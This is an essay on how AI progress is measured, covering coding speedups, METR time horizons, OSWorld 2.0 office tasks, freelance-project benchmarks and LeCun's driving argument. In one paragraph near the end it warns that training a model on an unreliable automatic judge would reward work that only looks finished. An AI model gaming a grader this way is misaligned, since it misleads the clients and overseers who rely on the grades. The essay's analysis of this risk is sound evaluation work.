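The study didn't assign AI tools to developers at random, and some developers may have adopted one because they were about to start a large project. It also leaves out most software that companies build for internal use, and measures quality only indirectly. But these limits don't easily explain why the effect shrinks steadily between writing code and releasing it.

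### How much a faster part speeds up the whole

Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose a new feature takes 40 hours, of which 10 go into writing code and 30 into deciding what it should do, reviewing it, testing it and releasing it. The figures are invented:

| Change | Writing | Everything else | Total | Speedup of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours | – |
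| Writing is twice as fast | 5 | 30 | 35 | 1.14 times |
| Writing is ten times as fast | 1 | 30 | 31 | 1.29 times |
| Writing takes no time | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1.33 times |
| Writing is ten times as fast, but review takes 5 hours longer | 1 | 35 | 36 | 1.11 times |

Amdahl's law applies here too, but people's work now sets the limit. Once writing code is ten times as fast, making it instant would save only one more hour, while shortening the other 30 hours by a tenth would save three.

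The table assumes that every feature needs a fixed amount of human work. In practice, teams can get by with somewhat less review per line when code is plentiful, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. Demirer and colleagues measure how easily one can replace the other with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without more human effort, and higher values mean that code can replace more of it. They estimate 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), one stage of production works like this:

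Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent with 2.8 times as much code and by 26 percent with unlimited code.

AI can also speed up the other stages. Bun's port went so quickly from start to merge because tests and AI reviewers did most of the checking, which left Sumner to supervise the process and read samples. Whether other projects can do the same depends largely on whether their developers can write tests they trust as much.

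### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress in AI programming uses self-contained tasks, which leave out these stages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The measure is a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

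METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as possible. It combines the times of those who succeed using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. If one person takes one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. In simplified form the curve is:

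Success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent time horizon is therefore one hour.

A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human four hours. It describes how difficult the tasks are, although many people think it means that an AI can work for four hours without help. The AI may finish such a task in 20 minutes or run all night, so the measure doesn't show how fast AI works. METR mentions that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and look up less, but it doesn't publish exact times.

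A large job isn't necessarily a long task either. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the Bun port was like this, because copies of Claude could translate many files independently. So Sumner's estimate that the port would take three engineers a year doesn't imply that Claude has a time horizon of three years.

The professionals in the comparison came to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows a program would be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. A model with a horizon of several hours can't take over every shorter task, because success half the time isn't enough when mistakes are serious or hard to notice. The horizon applies mainly to software. In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee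 in the real world at about two minutes.

### Why the test ran out

The original paper gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50 percent time horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is too wide to justify ranking it above a model with a four-hour horizon.

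The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. A test can't locate a model's limit if the model solves nearly everything in it. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the larger set nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to create, and METR has never timed people on most of the longest ones, so it relies on estimates of how long they would take.

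METR's 20 November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the problem in its title. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks of about one working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. This is second-hand, but it fits the earlier figures. Ten months of growth at that rate would take Opus 4.5's horizon from just under five hours to about 33 hours.

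Faisal also reports that no model was good enough on work that requires judgment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

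Naam's evidence is valuable because it comes from real work at two companies, but the slow growth between June and October comes from OpenAI's data alone and covers only about four months. Employees may also give better models harder assignments, which would hide some of the improvement. The title is too harsh on METR's chart, since METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. His criticism applies better to people who extend the chart's line and conclude that AI will soon do a researcher's job.

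### The laboratories' figures on their own work

AI companies have a direct interest in these numbers because they sell coding tools and because faster research would help them build the next model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI set the threshold and judged the result, and meeting it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

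Anthropic reported that Claude made one piece of code for training a model run about 52 times as fast. It also reported, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its overall progress. These results are compatible. The first figure measures the speed of a program that Claude improved, not the speed at which Claude or the company works. If such programs took up 5 percent of a research project's time, making them 52 times as fast would speed up the whole project by only about 5 percent. Leading a quarter of the work is a much broader contribution, but people still supervise that quarter and do much of the rest.

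### George Hotz on where AI beats him

Individual programmers can be more precise about what has changed, because they know what they could do themselves. On 30 November 2026 George Hotz, the well-known programmer behind tinygrad, a software library for running neural networks, published a post whose title makes a sweeping claim. The text of *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026) is more careful, and names three kinds of work in which models have overtaken him:

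- GPT-6.2 Astra often writes a better solution than he would for a small block of code. He also gave several models a university programming assignment, and it was the only one to pass all the hidden tests, with code a third as long as its competitors'.
- A Google model, Gemini Neon, writes better GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips.
- Claude Fable 5.2, directing several copies of Claude Opus, built a server that performs better than one he could build, "at least with any sort of time control".

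The last phrase comes from chess, where a time control limits how long players may think. Hotz leaves open whether he could match the server with unlimited time, so this example may show an advantage in speed more than in depth.

He compared the models only with himself, and the assignment is the only formal test he describes. But he is a demanding comparison for this kind of programming, which is his specialty, and as recently as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 he had expected progress to level off. His admission that the models outperform him is therefore more convincing than the same claim from a company. He says little about reviewing other people's code or deciding what to build, which take up much of the time between writing software and releasing it.

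## Driving, computer use and paid work

On 22 November 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Elon Musk's post about superintelligence (NDTV, 2026). "We still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", he wrote, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

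LeCun argues that AI can't drive everywhere or handle objects as a child does, and that it needs far more experience than a person to learn what it can do. These are separate failings, because a system can need more experience than people and still end up more skilled. KataGo needed far more games to learn Go than any professional plays in a lifetime, but it beats the professionals.

### Driverless taxis and robots

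A level 5 car can drive without human help in all conditions, as El Cronista explains. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, but they are level 4, so they operate only in areas and conditions their companies have approved. LeCun is therefore right about level 5. One reader objected that the label is irrelevant because "superhuman self driving cars" are already on the road.

Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* finds that driverless cars have reached mass-scale deployment "with promising early safety records". Waymo, a sister company of Google, has published comparisons in which its taxis had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, so outsiders should check it as they would any company's claim about its product.

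Such comparisons are fair only if the people drove on similar roads. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have three injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on highways, and do half their driving on each, for an average of two. A taxi fleet that stays in the city and also has two crashes per million miles looks no safer than the average driver, but it has a third fewer crashes per mile than people on the same streets. Comparing a fleet that drove only on highways with the same average would make it look safer than it is.

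Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries because they are rare. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have roughly a 30 percent chance of covering that distance without a death.

LeCun's 17-year-old is also a weak comparison for safety, since new drivers crash much more often per mile than experienced adults. A driverless taxi may well be safer than the teenager within its approved area, but the teenager can also drive in an unfamiliar town. The taxi has narrow superiority at best, and the reader who called it superhuman ignored its restriction to certain places. Neither LeCun nor the reader was discussing the system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, because driverless taxis run on specialized software, not a chatbot's language model.

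The remark about robots is harder to answer. Stanford HAI's report also finds that robots struggle in unstructured environments, such as an untidy kitchen. But general models are improving quickly. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and its predecessor 27.6 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the company's description of a video in which the model has real robots solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. Anthropic ran the RoboDojo test itself, and a promotional video doesn't show how often the robots fail. These results make LeCun's statement less secure than it was a year earlier, but they don't refute it.

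### Twenty hours or seventeen years

Another reader replied to LeCun that "technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training". LeCun has himself estimated how much data children take in. According to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, he assumes that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years and that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. The last two rows of this table extend his assumptions to the teenager:

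| Source of experience | Calculation | Data (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Text for a typical language model | 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60 |
| Four years of seeing | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | 115 |
| Seventeen years of seeing | 68,000 hours, at the same rate | 490 |
| Twenty hours of driving lessons | 20 hours, at the same rate | 0.14 |

The reader is right that the 20 hours of lessons leave out most of the learning. On these figures, the lessons provide about 0.03 percent of everything the teenager has seen. From the rest, the teenager learned how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and that a child may follow a ball into the road.

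The gap remains large even if we count all 17 years. One billion hours of driving data, the least that "billions" could mean, is 50 million times as long as the lessons and about 15,000 times as long as the teenager's whole waking life. Much of that data is presumably uneventful and of little use for training, but that could hardly explain a factor of 15,000.

Terabytes are a poor measure of experience, however, because one moment of vision looks much like the next, while text is compact. LeCun's estimate of two megabytes a second for vision is also very uncertain. Zheng and Meister's estimate for all the senses together is about 60 times higher.

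Counting words is simpler, and it supports LeCun's argument. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day (a generous assumption) takes in about 190 million words by age 17. A model's training set of 20 trillion tokens contains about 15 trillion words, roughly 80,000 times as many. People clearly need far less language than models do to learn to speak and reason.

A trained model can learn some new things quickly. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human testers to work out the ARC-AGI-3 games, and that comparison resembles LeCun's, since both sides brought years of earlier experience. A company also has to train its driving software only once and can then copy it into ten thousand cars, whereas every teenager needs lessons. LeCun's argument therefore shows an important difference in how people and AI learn, but it is weak evidence about which performs better afterward.

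### Long tasks on a computer

AI also fails at work done entirely on a screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its partners, introduced a benchmark of 108 office and everyday tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges and looking up personal details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives and changes what it should claim. If evidence is missing, it can ask a simulated user.

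In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. With credit for each part of a task, it scored 54.8 percent. The leading models had scored about 80 percent on the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the new tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

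A task counts as fully completed only if every checkpoint passes, as Epoch AI explains, and the average task has about 27. A person who passed each checkpoint 97 percent of the time would complete only 44 percent of such tasks, if mistakes were independent. Two annotators solved every task while checking its design, which shows that people can do the tasks but doesn't measure how often office workers would succeed. The 20.6 percent therefore shouldn't be compared with an assumed human score of 100 percent.

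Later scores are much higher, but companies obtained them under different conditions. All but the last row of this table come from Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results:

| Model | Partial score | Fully completed | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's makers, June version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, which helped make the benchmark |
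| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, August version |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | OpenAI, August version, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | Not given | Anthropic, version 2.1, offline tasks only |

Part of the five-month rise from the first row to the last comes from the test. In Anthropic's table for version 2.1, Fable 5.1 scores 83.5 percent and Astra 79.5 percent, six or seven points above their earlier results, with no announced change to either model. The partial score is also a poor measure of finished work, so the rise does not mean that AI went from doing half of office work to nearly all of it. An agent that got 24 of 27 details right on every expense claim would score 89 percent, even though the accounts department would reject every claim.

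### Where the agents go wrong

The benchmark's makers read through the agents' recorded attempts and found that clicking buttons and writing code were seldom the main problem. These are some of the failures they describe:

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Seeing | An advertisement kept moving, and the agent clicked where the close button had been in its last screenshot |
| Remembering | The agent collected exact reimbursement details early on and had lost some of them by the time it filled in the form |
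| Planning | A message changed the purchasing rules during the task, and the agent carried on under the old ones |
| Using tools | GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row |

The first failure was partly due to speed, since the agent understood the page correctly but acted too late. A model that writes faster than any person can still be too slow to click a moving pop-up, because it has to take a screenshot and think first.

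Agents also did little to correct themselves. Every model spent less than 7 percent of its effort on detecting and fixing mistakes. Some submitted an incomplete visa application instead of asking the user for the missing financial documents. Another found that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

These examples come from the models of early and mid-2026. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, *Computer Use*, shows that the leading agents still completed almost none of the longest tasks, however many steps they could take. Poor memory seems to be a large part of the reason, since agents repeated earlier work, missed updates and followed outdated plans.

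### Freelance projects

OSWorld 2.0 measures whether an agent gets every detail right, but a client cares whether the result is good enough to pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this. Alexandr Wang, a co-author, cited the Riemann proof a year later as a sign that machines were becoming smarter than the best experts.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60, though the median cost was $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each project therefore compares the AI with one trained professional working in their own specialty.

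| Model | Share of projects accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The best result rose from one project in 40 to two in five in about a year, but better models account for only part of this. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that makes the test with Scale Labs, describes a stronger harness for the mid-2026 results in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The harness gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized its work.

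Anthropic's product page doesn't state whether people or a program judged Fable 5.2's projects. This matters because an automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. It accepted Opus 4.8's projects at more than twice the rate people did. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, however, so Fable 5.2's lead over the others is more certain than its figure of 41.3 percent, provided the same kind of judge assessed them all.

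The low cost of AI is less of an advantage when most attempts fail. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If every project used the full budget, each accepted one would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged, and the client would still have to separate the acceptable work from the failures. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would mean about $363 per accepted project.

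Some of the rejected work looked fine at first. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still below professional quality.

Hinchcliffe (2026) warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the 41.3 percent isn't the share of jobs that AI can do. The projects exclude physical work, work whose success takes a long time to judge, and work that requires talking to the client, which many freelancers would consider a large part of the job. Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements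 on average. This doesn't mean that the models could take over 65 percent of the work.

### Why theorems can be easier than expense claims

A task that is easy for a person can be hard for an AI agent. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11 percent were easy for the agents and 44 percent were hard. In the freelance projects, models' success didn't fall as the human working time increased. METR's time horizons depend on success falling as tasks take people longer, so they can't simply be extended from software to other work.

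The oldest explanation is Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do well at checkers and intelligence tests but couldn't see and move around as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people aren't very good at it. This explains AI's difficulties with robots and moving pop-ups much better than its difficulties with expense claims, which evolution didn't prepare people for either.

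A newer explanation is that developers can train models much more effectively where a program can check the answer. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If five of 100 proofs are correct, Lean can pick them out without human help, and tests can do much the same for computer code. To train a model on expense claims this way, somebody first has to build the email account, the bank, the old reports and the list of checkpoints. OSWorld 2.0 required setting up 31 websites for 108 tasks.

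An unreliable automatic judge may even do harm. People had rejected, or would have rejected, at least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 projects that the Center for AI Safety's judge accepted. A model that learned from those verdicts would get most of its rewards for work that only looked finished, like the bathroom picture.

Checking can't be the whole explanation, because models also write very persuasive arguments, which no program can reliably mark. They could learn to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, but far fewer people have recorded how they file an expense claim, click by click, or how they pick up a wet glass. LeCun made a related point in 2024 when he said that most human knowledge "is actually not language".

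The two newer explanations are more hopeful for AI developers than Moravec's. If the difficulty comes from a lack of checks and recordings, companies can pay people to create both. The rapid progress on simulated robots and office tasks is consistent with companies having done so. The explanations also suggest that progress will be slowest where good work takes years to recognize, such as choosing a research direction or managing people.

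### Which claims the failures refute

These failures are not evidence against the narrower claim that AI exceeds humans at a particular task. An agent that can't submit an expense report may still be able to prove a theorem that no mathematician could.

These failures count against general superiority, but how much depends on whom AI is compared with. On the freelance test, even the best model fell short of the professionals on 59 percent of projects, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI surpasses trained people at nearly all intellectual work. The rejected projects don't show that AI is worse than an average adult at most things, because most adults couldn't design an engagement ring or animate an advertisement to a professional standard. Failures at short office tasks are stronger evidence against claims that AI surpasses average adults, because ordinary people do such tasks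 every day.

Driving and robotics matter less if the claim is only about intellectual tasks. LeCun could reply that judging what a cyclist will do next is intellectual work, and Musk's post didn't define superintelligence narrowly enough to exclude it. LeCun's examples are a fair answer to a claim that broad, though they would be a poor answer to the narrower claim that AI has become superhuman at mathematics.

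Reports of AI failures also go out of date quickly. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reported to managers that agents succeeded at less than 5 percent of the freelance projects and that the figure had "barely moved" by the middle of the year. Fable 5 then tripled that rate, and Fable 5.2 raised it to 41.3 percent in November. One reader who answered LeCun said he sounded like people in 2024 who mocked ChatGPT for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

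LeCun's argument has changed little since April 2024, when he said that a system smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* opened by saying he believed AI would never be smarter than humans, but further down quoted him as saying that machines would surpass human intelligence "eventually". He was predicting that this would take a long time, and a list of what AI can't do in one month is weak evidence for how long it will take.
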